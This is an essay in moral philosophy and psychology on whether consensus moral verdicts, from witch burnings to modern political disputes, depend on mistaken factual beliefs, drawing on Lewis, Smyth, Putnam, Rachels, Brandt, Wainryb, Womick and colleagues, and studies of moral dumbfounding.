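# Consensus moral verdicts that rest on mistaken empirical beliefs

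## How a moral verdict can depend on a factual belief

A moral judgement about a particular act or policy usually draws on two beliefs at once, one about what is right in general and one about what has happened or will happen. If the second belief is false, a whole society can condemn or approve of something that it would have judged differently with better information. The execution of supposed witches in early modern Europe is a familiar example. The criminal code of the Holy Roman Empire, known as the Carolina, became law in 1532, and its article 109 told judges to put to death by fire anyone who had harmed people by sorcery. Courts in Germany alone executed some twenty-five thousand people, by the count in Magzter's copy of *Witchy Women*, a magazine article on the trials. The reasoning behind such a sentence fits into three lines:

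1. A court may put to death anyone who kills by secret means. (principle)
2. This woman killed her neighbour by secret means, namely sorcery. (factual premise)
3. The court may put this woman to death. (verdict)

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. But sorcery kills nobody, so the second line was false of every woman who stood trial, which leaves the third unsupported. The first line doesn't depend on sorcery. A judge who stops believing in sorcery can still apply the first line and sentence poisoners to death without contradicting himself.

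Showing that the premise is false only removes the reason for the execution. Showing that the execution was wrong takes a further principle, that a court may not kill someone who has done nothing to deserve it. The Carolina evidently relied on that principle too, since its rules of evidence would otherwise have had no use. It required two credible, unpaid accusers where one accuser had been enough before. According to the notes to the University of Oregon's *Constitutio Criminalis Carolina*, an online edition of excerpts, judges also needed legally sufficient indications of guilt before they could order torture, and everyone knew that pain compromised the confession it produced. Under article 44, one such indication was that the accused had threatened somebody with sorcery and the threatened person had then come to harm. These rules guarded against convicting the wrong woman, but they did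 not test whether anyone could kill by sorcery.

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1952), in *Mere Christianity*, used the case against a man who had offered the witch burnings as proof that morality changes from age to age. If we really thought that people with powers from the devil were going about killing their neighbours, Lewis answered, we would all agree that they deserved the death penalty if anyone did, so the difference between us and the witch-burners is one of fact. The "if anyone" matters, because it allows even an opponent of capital punishment to agree with him. His answer does not meet every objection to the trials, since someone who thinks it wrong to convict on tortured confessions would object to them even in a world with witches in it. Lewis is right about the structure, though. A person can accept the old principle about killers whole and still reject every one of the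 verdicts. (He went on to compare the change to that of a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks the mice have gone, and denied that it was any moral advance, which is a separate and more contestable claim.)

### Verdicts, principles and two kinds of disagreement

A *moral verdict* is a judgement that a particular act, policy or practice is right, wrong or permissible. A *factual premise* is an empirical belief, true or false, that someone combines with a *moral principle*, a general evaluative claim, to derive a verdict. A *consensus verdict* is a moral verdict that a clear majority of the relevant population holds.

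Two people who give opposite verdicts may disagree about the facts or about moral principles. Their disagreement is *derivative* if agreeing on all the relevant facts would end it, and *basic* if it would not. The topic alone does not show which kind a disagreement is. Capital punishment, for example, can produce both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who hold opposing views on it because they have different beliefs about the effects of permitting executions. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Epistemology* describes people who agree that the death penalty has no general deterrent value but still disagree about whether it is right, because one of them thinks that death fits certain crimes whatever its consequences.

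Philosophers also speak of *radical* disagreement, which would persist even in the most favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope for. This is stricter than basic disagreement. If two people agree on every fact but still differ because one of them has a stake in the outcome or has not thought very hard, their disagreement is basic but not radical.

The witch trials show how the same verdict can rest on different principles. Franciscus Agricola, in *Gründtlicher Bericht, ob Zauberey die argste vnd grewlichste sünd auff Erden sey*, a 1597 treatise on whether sorcery is the worst of sins, reported that the criminal ordinance of Electoral Saxony had sorcerers burned for their alliance with the devil, even if they had harmed nobody. A Bavarian law of 1611, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces in English, went further and forbade courts to distinguish between charms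 meant to help livestock, people or crops and charms meant to hurt them. A village healer who had muttered a charm over a sick cow had done what the Bavarian law prohibited, so the factual premise in her case was true. Anyone who thinks her punishment was wrong has to dispute the principle or the theology behind it.

### Three conditions for a genuine case

The accusation that a majority bases its morals on bad information is easy to make and often fails. It is correct only if a clear majority holds the verdict, good evidence shows that the factual premise is false, and the verdict would change if the premise changed.

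A claim about a consensus moral verdict should specify a place and a date, because the consensus can change. Condemnation of gay sex was the dominant view in America and Europe until recently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology, the dominant view there is now that gay sex is not inherently impure or unacceptable. Even if the remaining critics are misinformed about homosexuality, their verdict is no longer the consensus in those places.

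The requirement of good evidence rules out more cases than one might expect. Suppose that most people in some country condemn euthanasia because they believe that God clearly forbids it in the Bible. Their belief is not itself a moral claim, and it may well be what divides them from their opponents. But inquiry has not settled whether the belief is true, whereas it has settled whether spells kill cattle. An opponent who calls the verdict a factual error is therefore assuming that the belief is false, which is the point in dispute.

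Showing that a moral verdict rests on a mistaken belief requires evidence against the belief, not just a lack of proof for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that scientists generally take more care to avoid announcing an effect that does not exist than to avoid missing one that does. If tests on a new chemical are inconclusive, textbooks will not say that it is harmful. People who believe it is harmful anyway have gone beyond the evidence, but nobody has shown that they are wrong, and there may be decent reasons to act on the suspicion in the meantime.

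The verdict's dependence on the premise is the hardest of the three to establish. In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Nicholas Smyth (2019) imagines a man who says that we ought to exterminate cockroaches and, when asked why, answers that they spread disease. His argument is valid if we add the principle that we ought to exterminate whatever spreads disease. But the man most likely just finds cockroaches disgusting, and would be just as keen to exterminate them if he saw good evidence that they spread nothing. Smyth concludes that the factual reason a person gives for a verdict is only very weak evidence of what the verdict rests on.

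A verdict can also survive a correction because another belief supports it. A Saxon judge who believed that the accused had killed her neighbour and had sworn herself to the devil would still have burned her after giving up just one of these beliefs, though both supported the verdict. A correction can also change some people's minds without changing the consensus. If most people still hold the verdict afterwards, the consensus did not depend on the error, even though the verdicts of those who changed their minds did.

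### What a false premise is not

Sometimes a moral verdict is wrong because the principle behind it is mistaken, even though the factual belief is true. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. Smyth argues that this doubt did not rest on a false belief about biology. Peter was addressing Jews directly and trying to argue with them, so he can hardly have thought that they lacked the intellect that separates people from animals. He condemned them for denying the divinity of Jesus, and it was true that they denied it. His error was to think that anyone who denies this loses the standing of a human being, and more information about Jews would not have corrected that error.

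An argument can also fail because its verdict does not follow from its premises. A shopkeeper may be entitled to keep thieves out of his shop, and it may be true that one neighbourhood has twice as many thieves per head as the next. It does not follow that he may turn away everyone from the first neighbourhood, most of whom have never stolen anything. Correcting him requires pointing out the gap in his reasoning, not giving him new facts. By contrast, when someone invents a reason after reaching a verdict, as the cockroach-hater probably did, the verdict does not depend on whether that reason is true.

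It is seldom clear whether a historical moral verdict rested on a factual belief. Ralph Wedgwood, in a passage that Smyth quotes, traces Aristotle's defence of slavery to the false belief that non-Greeks were so inferior in mind that it was in their own interest to live as slaves. On this account, Aristotle shared our moral principles but was wrong about the facts. Smyth replies that Wedgwood gives no evidence that the belief produced the verdict. One could also doubt that Aristotle shared our principles, since even if some people did need others to manage their affairs, a guardian could do that without owning them.

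### Premises that are partly evaluative

Peter's word "human" seemed to be a biological term but marked moral standing. Smyth calls such concepts covertly moral, and "person" in the abortion debate is another example. Both sides agree that killing a person is seriously wrong, but they cannot settle by observation whether a fetus is a person, because speakers apply the word partly according to the moral view they already hold.

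The philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that fact and value are mixed throughout ordinary language, which he called entanglement. His main example is "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher, and does not need to add that he is a bad teacher. Yet a historian can write that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions and simply be recording what happened. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate *thick*.

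Defenders of a sharp line between fact and value have tried to split concepts such as "cruel" into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. R. M. Hare suggested that the descriptive part of "cruel" is something like "causing to suffer deeply", with a judgement of wrongness added. Putnam replies that nobody can state the descriptive part without using "cruel" or a synonym. Before anaesthesia every surgeon caused great pain, but surgeons were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop a great talent from developing may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. To see which acts count as cruel, one must be able to adopt, at least in imagination, the evaluative point of view from which the word makes sense.

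Much the same is true of the words people use to state the factual premises of policy disputes. Whether a wasted talent or an offended conscience counts as "harm" depends on what one thinks is good for a person, so counting injuries will not settle it. Researchers on Phil-RISK, a project on the philosophy of risk, concluded that "risk" and "safety" are also thick concepts, which no purely descriptive analysis will capture. Their conclusion is reported in the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

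Even the technical definition of risk includes a value judgment. In professional risk analysis, according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the risk of an event is its probability multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. Analysts often use the number of deaths as that measure. Suppose that one power station has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, while the smoke from another kills one person every year. The expected number of deaths is one a year for both, since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Someone can accept this arithmetic and still call the first station more dangerous, perhaps because she thinks it worse for a thousand people to die together than one by one, or because she cares about injuries, which a count of deaths leaves out. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's sense of how serious a risk is also depends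 on whether they have control over it and whether it seems to involve tampering with nature. Accident statistics could not show that they are wrong to care about these things.

Even when a factual premise is entangled with values, it usually has a measurable part that can be corrected, such as a frequency or a death rate. Sven Ove Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, holds that risk is both fact-laden and value-laden and that the real challenge is to identify the components. The Phil-RISK researchers likewise found that the evaluative side of risk does not threaten its objective side. A hiker who thinks that grass snakes are poisonous is mistaken, whatever her values. A tobacco lobbyist and a health campaigner could use the same method to check the claim that about half of all smokers have their lives shortened by a smoking-related disease.

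Putnam's argument does not refute this reply, because the reply allows "dangerous" to mean more than its measurable core. It requires only that the person who uses the word also relies on some belief about how often people are hurt, and that this belief can be true or false by itself. Uses of "dangerous" nearly always meet this requirement, but Peter's use of "human" did not meet the equivalent one.

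Correcting people's beliefs about a technology's death rate may not change their moral verdict on it. If they condemn the technology because others imposed it on them without asking, they can accept the new figure and keep the verdict. It would be a mistake to accuse them of ignoring the evidence, because their verdict never depended on the death rate.

The same distinction applies to language models, whose answers to moral questions sometimes differ from the majority's. A model may weigh the moral considerations better than most people do, or it may weigh them the same way but hold truer beliefs. Suppose a witch court in 1600 could have consulted a model, and it advised acquittal. The model might have rejected burning as a punishment for anyone, or it might only have lacked the belief that sorcery kills. The advice would have been the same either way, so the judges would have had to ask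 whether a poisoner should be burned to find out which reason applied.

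## How much moral disagreement comes from different beliefs about the facts

A witch-court judge and a modern critic may share a principle about killers and still give opposite verdicts on the accused, because they disagree about whether she killed anyone. If most moral disagreements between societies are like this one, people agree about morals far more than they seem to. A relativist can accept much of that claim. In *Ethical Relativity*, Westermarck (1932) denied that moral judgements are objectively true, but he traced much of their variation to differences in belief and in knowledge of the consequences of conduct. He attributed the widespread killing of newborns in some societies mainly to hardship.

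### One name for different acts

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in *Ethical Relativity?* (*Mind*, 1939) that people judge behaviour together with what they take the situation to be, which he called its situational meaning. Take lending at interest. A medieval borrower was typically someone in need who spent the money on food, so a lender who charged him interest was profiting from his distress. A borrower in a capitalist economy typically puts the money into a business and pays the lender out of what it earns. Someone can condemn the first loan and approve of the second on the same principle.

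Solomon Asch (1952) developed the idea in his textbook *Social Psychology*. One of his examples is a society in which sons kill their parents while the parents are still healthy. The sons believe that people live on in the next world in the condition in which they died, so a parent who dies frail will be frail forever. They therefore see the killing as a kindness. Asch argued that such moral differences often lie in what people are judging rather than in how they judge it.

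In the lending example, a medieval preacher and a modern banker only seem to disagree because they use one word for two practices. Neither has to be mistaken, and they could agree about both loans if someone described them fully. The sons who kill their parents, however, do disagree with us, because they hold a different belief about the afterlife. If agreeing about the afterlife would end that dispute, then the moral disagreement derives from the factual one.

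Inuit families sometimes killed newborns, more often girls than boys. In *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), James Rachels argues that they did this because of harsh conditions, and not, as outsiders thought, because they cared less about their children. He says a mother might nurse a child for four years and had to carry it as the family moved, so she could look after only so many. Men often died hunting, and on his figures there would have been about one and a half women for every man if families had spared all the girls. Parents also tried to have a child adopted before resorting to killing it. On this account, the Inuit were right about their circumstances, which forced choices on them that richer people never face.

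Rachels's other example is a poor society whose members will not eat cows even when they are hungry. They believe that human souls enter the bodies of animals after death, so a cow may be somebody's grandmother. Rachels says we agree with them that it is wrong to eat our grandmothers, and disagree only about whether the cow is one.

Rachels shows that a large difference in practice can coexist with a shared principle, but he picked his examples to fit, so they don't show that it usually does. They also don't show that people who avoid beef because of a belief about souls would start eating it if they gave up that belief. Those people might also revere cows for their milk, or think it wrong to kill any animal that has done them no harm. The man who hates cockroaches in Smyth's example also had a factual reason ready, and it made no difference to what he wanted done.

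### Brandt's search for a factual difference

In the 1940s the philosopher Richard Brandt interviewed Hopi people in Arizona about their moral views, and he published the results as *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied strings to the birds' legs and played with them. The play was rough and the birds seldom lived long, but the adults did not object. Most white Americans of the time would have called this play cruel.

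If Duncker was right, some belief about birds should have explained the difference. The Hopi might have thought that birds feel no pain, or that animals that suffer are rewarded in an afterlife. Brandt looked for such beliefs but found none that accounted for the difference. He cautiously concluded that the Hopi and their white neighbours probably disagreed at a basic level about how much an animal's suffering matters.

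Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), doubted that an outsider could establish that a moral disagreement involves no difference in factual beliefs. People often don't state the assumptions that matter most to them, so an interviewer who asks about pain and the afterlife may miss the one that explains the verdict. This is a fair criticism, but it applies equally to claims that a factual difference does explain a disagreement. If a fieldworker cannot tell whether the Hopi saw the game as we would, Rachels cannot tell either whether somebody spares a cow because they believe it may have their grandmother's soul.

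Moral disagreement can also come from inattention, rather than from ignorance or a different principle. A Hopi father could have known that the birds were in pain but never given it much thought. His disagreement with the critics would then be basic, because new information would not have changed his mind. But seeing one dying bird up close might have changed it, in which case the disagreement would not have been radical.

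### Ruling out the other explanations

In *How to Argue about Disagreement*, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) propose a more systematic way to investigate whether any moral disagreement would persist among people who were fully informed, rational and impartial. They call an explanation "defusing" if it implies that the disagreement would not persist among such people. Defusing explanations include error about the non-moral facts, partiality (as when a landlord and a tenant disagree about rent control) and bad reasoning. Doris and Plakias take a well-documented disagreement and look for evidence that any of these explanations applies. If they find none, they treat the disagreement as probably fundamental.

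Their main case comes from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996), who argued in *Culture of Honor* that white men in the American South are more willing than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. In surveys, southerners approved more than northerners of violence in self-protection or in response to an affront, but not of violence in general. In one experiment, a man working for the researchers bumped into some male students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 per cent in the southerners he insulted and by 42 per cent in those he left alone. The insult made little difference to northerners, whose cortisol rose by 33 per cent if they were insulted and 39 per cent if they were not.

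Doris and Plakias find no factual mistake behind this disagreement. Northerners and southerners both recognise insults, and neither group shows any sign of reasoning worse or being more partial than the other. One might reply on Duncker's behalf that we should be slower to rule out a factual difference, because Nisbett and Cohen themselves suggest one. They trace the code of honour to herding economies, where a man who let an insult pass invited others to steal his animals. A southerner who still believes that backing down invites attack holds a factual belief that a northerner may reject. Cortisol levels cannot show whether his approval of the violence depends on that belief.

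Doris and Plakias also describe a study in which American and Chinese participants read about an official who could prevent a deadly riot by having an innocent man punished. The Chinese participants were less inclined to condemn the official. Although everyone read the same story, they may still have disagreed about the facts, because readers can doubt what a story tells them, for instance that the punishment would stop the riot. The Chinese participants were also more inclined to hold the would-be rioters responsible, so the two groups may not have had quite the same act in mind, which is the kind of difference Duncker suspected.

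### Changing the supposed facts

Researchers can also ask people what they would say if the facts were different. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues introduced the term *informational assumptions* in 1987 for the factual premises of people's moral judgements. In *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, Wainryb (1991) examined these assumptions by asking young people about a father who hits his son.

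In one version of the story, the father spanks the boy because he keeps misbehaving. Respondents who thought children learn from a spanking tended to accept this, and those who thought they don't tended to condemn it. Wainryb then asked them to suppose the opposite, and their verdicts tended to change to match. This is a *stipulation test*, in which people give a verdict while supposing that a named factual premise is true, or that it is false. In another version, the father hits his son out of frustration. Respondents condemned this whatever they believed about spanking and learning, as one would expect, since this father isn't trying to teach anything.

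The second version makes the first more informative because respondents who were going along with the interviewer, or who thought that fathers may do as they like, should have answered differently about the frustrated father. Respondents seem to have shared the principle that a parent may hurt a child only for the child's good. If so, their disagreement about discipline came largely from different beliefs about whether spanking teaches children anything. But it is easy to accept a supposition during an interview. A man who says he would condemn spanking if it taught children nothing may decide, when he sees real evidence that it teaches them nothing, that it is justified for some other reason.

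For *Judging Social Issues*, Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) interviewed high-school and college students about abortion, homosexuality and pornography, and about killing and rape for comparison. The students agreed that killing and rape were wrong, whether or not a law forbade them. They were divided on the other topics, and their verdicts varied with their assumptions. Students who condemned abortion tended to think that the fetus was already a human life, and those who condemned homosexuality tended to think it unnatural or the result of some abnormality. Verdicts on pornography varied with beliefs about the harm it does. Some students who called homosexuality or pornography wrong still thought that the law should leave it to the individual.

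These assumptions about pornography, homosexuality and abortion are not all equally factual. Researchers can investigate whether pornography makes men violent. They can also investigate what causes homosexuality, but having a cause does not make it an abnormality in the sense its critics intend, just as having a cause does not make left-handedness one. The assumption about abortion is the hardest to treat as factual, because two students who agree on every stage of a fetus's development may still disagree about whether the word "person" applies to it. Classifying that dispute as a difference in informational assumptions makes moral disagreement seem to depend more on factual disagreement than it does.

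### A null result

Rampy's doctoral dissertation, *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?* (2015), reported a result that seems to contradict Wainryb's. Rampy tested whether factual assumptions help to cause moral judgements, or whether judgements come from intuition and people produce the assumptions afterwards to justify them. In his first study, liberals and conservatives filled in a questionnaire on moral relevance while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In his second, they read about a government that violated a minority's rights, set in the United States, Iran or an invented country called Kasbara. Neither group's judgements differed significantly between the conditions in either study. Rampy took this to support the intuition view.

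Questionnaires about moral relevance usually measure how much a consideration, such as whether anyone suffered, matters to respondents when they decide what is right or wrong, which is close to measuring their moral principles. On Duncker's view, people's principles should stay the same when they imagine living in another country, while their verdicts on particular acts change. Both views therefore predict unchanged answers, so the first study cannot decide between them.

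The second study did ask about a particular act, but participants in every condition were told the fact that mattered most, that the government was violating a minority's rights. Someone who condemns that in Iran has the same reason to condemn it in America. A better test would have varied a fact that might change the verdict, such as whether the minority was planning an armed revolt. Changing the country's name changes a participant's factual beliefs only if he infers something from the name, and different participants may infer different things.

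A non-significant difference is also weak evidence of no difference, unless the study was large enough to detect one that matters. At most, Rampy's result shows that naming a friendly, hostile or unknown country does not much change these particular answers. That counts against a crude version of the factual view, in which every association with a foreign group shifts people's morals. It does not count against Wainryb's finding, because she changed the belief that her respondents had given as their reason.

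Other researchers have found that the moral values people endorse sometimes depend on which group they are asked about. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends on the Target Group* reports two studies that varied the political group in the questions. In one of the studies, conservatives endorsed care more strongly than liberals did when the target was a conservative group, a reversal of the usual pattern. But conservatives also put more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity when the target was politically moderate. The researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives have partly different values and also favor their own side, neither of which is a mistake about the facts.

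*Ignorance and Moral Judgment* reports experiments that varied how much participants knew about the consequences of an action. The researchers did not predict in which direction ignorance would shift people's verdicts, but they found broad support for the view that verdicts depend on such knowledge. Hardly anyone would deny that a person's verdict can respond to information. The experiments do not show why two groups disagree, since liberals and conservatives might respond to each new fact in the same way and remain equally far apart.

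### Assumptions about who is vulnerable

In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues argue that everyone condemns acts in proportion to the harm they see in them, and that liberals and conservatives disagree because they have different beliefs about who is easily harmed. They call these beliefs "assumptions of vulnerability" and count them among Turiel's informational assumptions. An earlier version of the paper reports a pilot and eight studies, all with American participants. The published version has twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to a University at Buffalo news article (Manne, 2026).

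Participants rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that a target is especially vulnerable to being harmed, to mistreatment and to victimization, and the measure is the average of the three ratings. In the pilot, an orphan girl scored 4.13 and the head of a Fortune 500 company 1.85. Liberals gave higher scores than conservatives to undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people and the environment. Conservatives gave higher scores to state troopers, corporate leaders, God and the Bible. On average, both sides rated the first group of targets as more vulnerable than the second, so they disagree less about the order than about the size of the gap.

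In one study, researchers tested how well the vulnerability scores predict moral verdicts by asking 400 people to rate the immorality of six acts. They expected liberals to object more to detaining illegal immigrants for a long time at the Mexican border, a florist refusing to work for a gay couple, and a vote to remove environmental protections. They expected conservatives to object more to firing two state troopers who had used excessive force on an abusive teenager, burning a flag, and defacing a Bible. The researchers first predicted the verdicts from political ideology alone and then added the vulnerability scores.

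| | Acts that liberals condemn more | Acts that conservatives condemn more |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in verdicts explained by ideology alone | 31% | 21% |
| Further variance explained by vulnerability scores | 11% | 10% |
| Weight of conservatism before adding the scores | −0.47 | 0.39 |
| Weight of conservatism after adding them | −0.29 | 0.26 |

The weights are standardised, so a weight of −0.47 means that someone one standard deviation more conservative than another person rated the acts 0.47 standard deviations less immoral on average. Among people with equal vulnerability scores, the difference was 0.29, so about three-fifths of the association with ideology remained. For the acts that conservatives condemn more, two-thirds remained. The remainder may not all be basic moral disagreement, because the researchers did not ask about other relevant beliefs, such as whether detention deters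 people from crossing the border.

The figures for single disputes are smaller or missing. Another study, with 932 participants, averaged responses to scenarios in pairs. One pair combined reporting a family of illegal immigrants to the police with a transgender person's use of a bathroom. Another combined showing a police officer no respect with anarchist guides for children. With ideology and general moral values controlled for, vulnerability scores explained a further 5 per cent of the variance for the pair that included immigration and 2 per cent for the pair that included policing.

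The eight studies address abortion only through ratings of fetuses. Conservatives rated a four-week-old fetus as more vulnerable than liberals did, and people who rated it as more vulnerable also tended to say that it deserved moral protection. But the researchers did not ask these participants whether abortion is wrong. Someone can believe that a fetus is vulnerable and deserves protection and still think that a woman may end her pregnancy.

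*New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more direct comparison from the published version, in which 484 people gave their positions on eight disputed issues, including transgender rights and the regulation of health insurance. On issues involving the environment or marginalised groups, vulnerability scores predicted positions much better than a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory did. That theory says that liberals and conservatives draw on different basic concerns, such as care on one side and loyalty or purity on the other.

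Womick and colleagues criticise moral foundations theory as circular, because it predicts moral judgements from answers that are themselves moral judgements. Their own measure is open to a milder form of the same criticism. "Mistreatment" means wrongful treatment, and a victim is normally someone others have wronged. A man who sees nothing wrong with deporting immigrants will not count deportation as mistreatment, so he may give immigrants a lower score than his neighbour does because their moral verdicts differ, even though the two agree about everything that happens to immigrants.

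Conservatives rated sacred objects such as the flag and the Bible as more vulnerable than liberals did. The researchers argue that conservatives meant this literally, since they also rated these objects as more alive. But on a scale from 1 to 5, the sacred objects' average rating for being alive was only 1.40, compared with 1.06 for a frying pan and a block of concrete and 4.86 for young children. The sacred objects scored 2.38 for vulnerability. People who find a flag vulnerable but hardly alive probably mean that others can desecrate it, not that it would feel anything. The researchers also stress that harm is subjective and decline to call such ratings wrong. Even if the ratings explain the disagreement, then, they contain no factual error to correct.

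The correlations also do not show which way the influence runs. Believing that police officers are vulnerable may lead people to condemn disrespect towards them, condemning the disrespect may lead people to see officers as its victims, or loyalty to the police may produce both. The scores were stable over a week, and they correlated (at between 0.31 and 0.45) with a test in which people guessed whether an unfamiliar Chinese character meant something vulnerable just after a word such as "rainforest" had flashed up. This suggests that participants were not making up their answers on the spot. It does not show what produced the answers, because a settled loyalty would produce equally stable and quick ones.

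To test causation, the researchers ran an experiment with 506 people. All of them read about Nicole, the wealthy head of an investment bank, who is walking to her car in a garage after work when it is almost dark. James, a homeless man at the entrance, asks her for money and she hurries past. One group then wrote a few sentences about how Nicole might be vulnerable, a second group did the same for James, and a third wrote nothing. The groups' average ratings of how wrongly Nicole had acted, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 3.85, 4.38 and 4.34 respectively. Thinking about Nicole's vulnerability therefore made people more lenient. Thinking about James's made practically no difference compared with writing nothing, perhaps because people already regarded him as very vulnerable. Dolan reports that thinking about James's vulnerability made Nicole's behaviour seem significantly more wrong, but that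 holds only in comparison with the group that wrote about Nicole.

The setting suggests a simpler explanation for the leniency. Anyone asked to list the ways a woman alone in a dark garage could come to harm will soon think of an attack, and fear of an attack is a good excuse for hurrying past a stranger. Participants may have come to see the rich woman as frightened rather than too mean to help. Asch would have called that a change in the object of judgement. It supports the general idea that verdicts depend on how people understand a situation, but it is less informative about whether a lasting belief about CEOs as a class explains anyone's politics.

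Soter, Ramirez and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) provide evidence closer to a real dispute in *U.S. citizens' judgments of moral transgressions against fellow citizens, refugees, and undocumented immigrants*. Using both experiments and correlations, they found that people judge it worse to harm those they see as more vulnerable. They describe perceived vulnerability as only part of the mechanism, along with sympathy for the group. Correcting a belief about how badly off refugees are would not address differences in sympathy for them.

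## Whether the belief supports the verdict or the verdict supports the belief

A villager who already hated an old woman would have found it easy to believe that she had bewitched his cow. Sorcery was not his reason for condemning her if his hatred led him to believe in it. If someone had convinced him that spells can't hurt cattle, he might have accused her of poisoning the cow instead.

Some psychologists think that people commonly sense at once that an act is wrong and then adopt factual beliefs that justify condemning it. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call the second step "factualization". If they are right, beliefs about harm would still correlate with verdicts in surveys, but only because the verdicts produced the beliefs, so correcting the beliefs would not change the verdicts.

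### Offences without a victim

In *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, Jonathan Haidt (1992) looked at how people judge acts that offend them but hurt nobody. He and his colleagues interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. Half were adults and half were children aged 10 to 12, with equal numbers of richer and poorer people in each group. They heard stories about a woman who cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces, a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, a son who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, and a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret. The adults also heard about a man who buys a dead chicken each week and has sex with it before cooking and eating it.

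After each story the interviewer asked how wrong the act was and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the participant. The interviewer also asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be wrong in a country where it was the custom. Poorer adults in Philadelphia rated the stories, excluding the chicken one, an average of 72 on a scale from 0 ("perfectly OK") to 100 ("very wrong"). Students at the university nearby rated the same stories an average of 28.

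In 62 per cent of cases, participants said that the act hurt nobody. Many condemned it anyway, but they can't have invented a harm to justify the verdict, since they denied there was one. They seem to have relied on a different principle, for instance that one should not treat a flag or a pet with disrespect. These answers support Haidt's main conclusion that, for many people, morality covers more than harm.

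Only the remaining 38 per cent of cases, in which participants named a victim, bear on whether the belief or the verdict came first. Sometimes the belief could well have come first, since a person who thinks the dead watch over the living has a reason to think the broken promise insulted the mother. But Haidt suspected that many participants had made up a victim after condemning the act. They were quick to call it wrong and then struggled to say whom it hurt, and one suggested that the pieces of flag might clog the woman's sink.

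He also had a statistical argument. Whether an act would bother participants predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it hurt anyone. But someone who condemns eating the dog will presumably be bothered by seeing it, so the question may have measured the verdict a second time, which weakens the evidence. The pattern also didn't hold among the Philadelphia students, for whom beliefs about harm were if anything the better predictor, though the difference was not statistically significant.

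### Moral dumbfounding

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, argued with their participants, about thirty students at the University of Virginia. In the story that became famous, the siblings Julie and Mark decide to have sex once while on holiday in France. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. If a student objected that a child might have birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. If a student said that the siblings would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that no harm was done.

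The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. The other 68 per cent still condemned it, and many of them had run out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". The evidence for this influential finding was thin. The study appeared as a report from a university psychology department, and eighteen years later it was still the only direct evidence, according to *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis.

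Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, offered the simpler explanation that students did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

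The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. None of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. The students chose their reasons from a printed list, to which they could add, and chose again after the interviewer told them that no harm had occurred or would occur. The average number of reasons fell from about two to 0.3. At least once, 15 of the 21 chose the option that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. They looked dumbfounded, but when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

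The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them. Six could not explain it, and most of the others said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. So they were judging siblings as they thought siblings really are, even though the reasons they gave were about the siblings in the story.

Twelve of the 21 students had also said that the act was wrong because it *could have* harmed the siblings emotionally, and telling them that nothing bad happened did not answer that objection. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, and a student could think the same of Julie and Mark.

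In their last study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students about the story. Four weeks later they asked the same students whether they believed the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Just 14 answered yes to both, which left them without a reason to condemn the siblings, and only four of the 14 had condemned them. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third explained that he had only meant to report the prevailing norm. The fourth kept both the verdict and the principle, though he admitted that they were inconsistent, so one student in 53, or about 2 per cent, was dumbfounded.

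One in 14 would be a fairer figure, because the other 39 had a possible reason for condemning the act and so could not count as dumbfounded. But those 39 may not have relied on that reason. The students gave their verdicts a month before anyone asked them about harm, and they could have come to expect harm because they disapproved.

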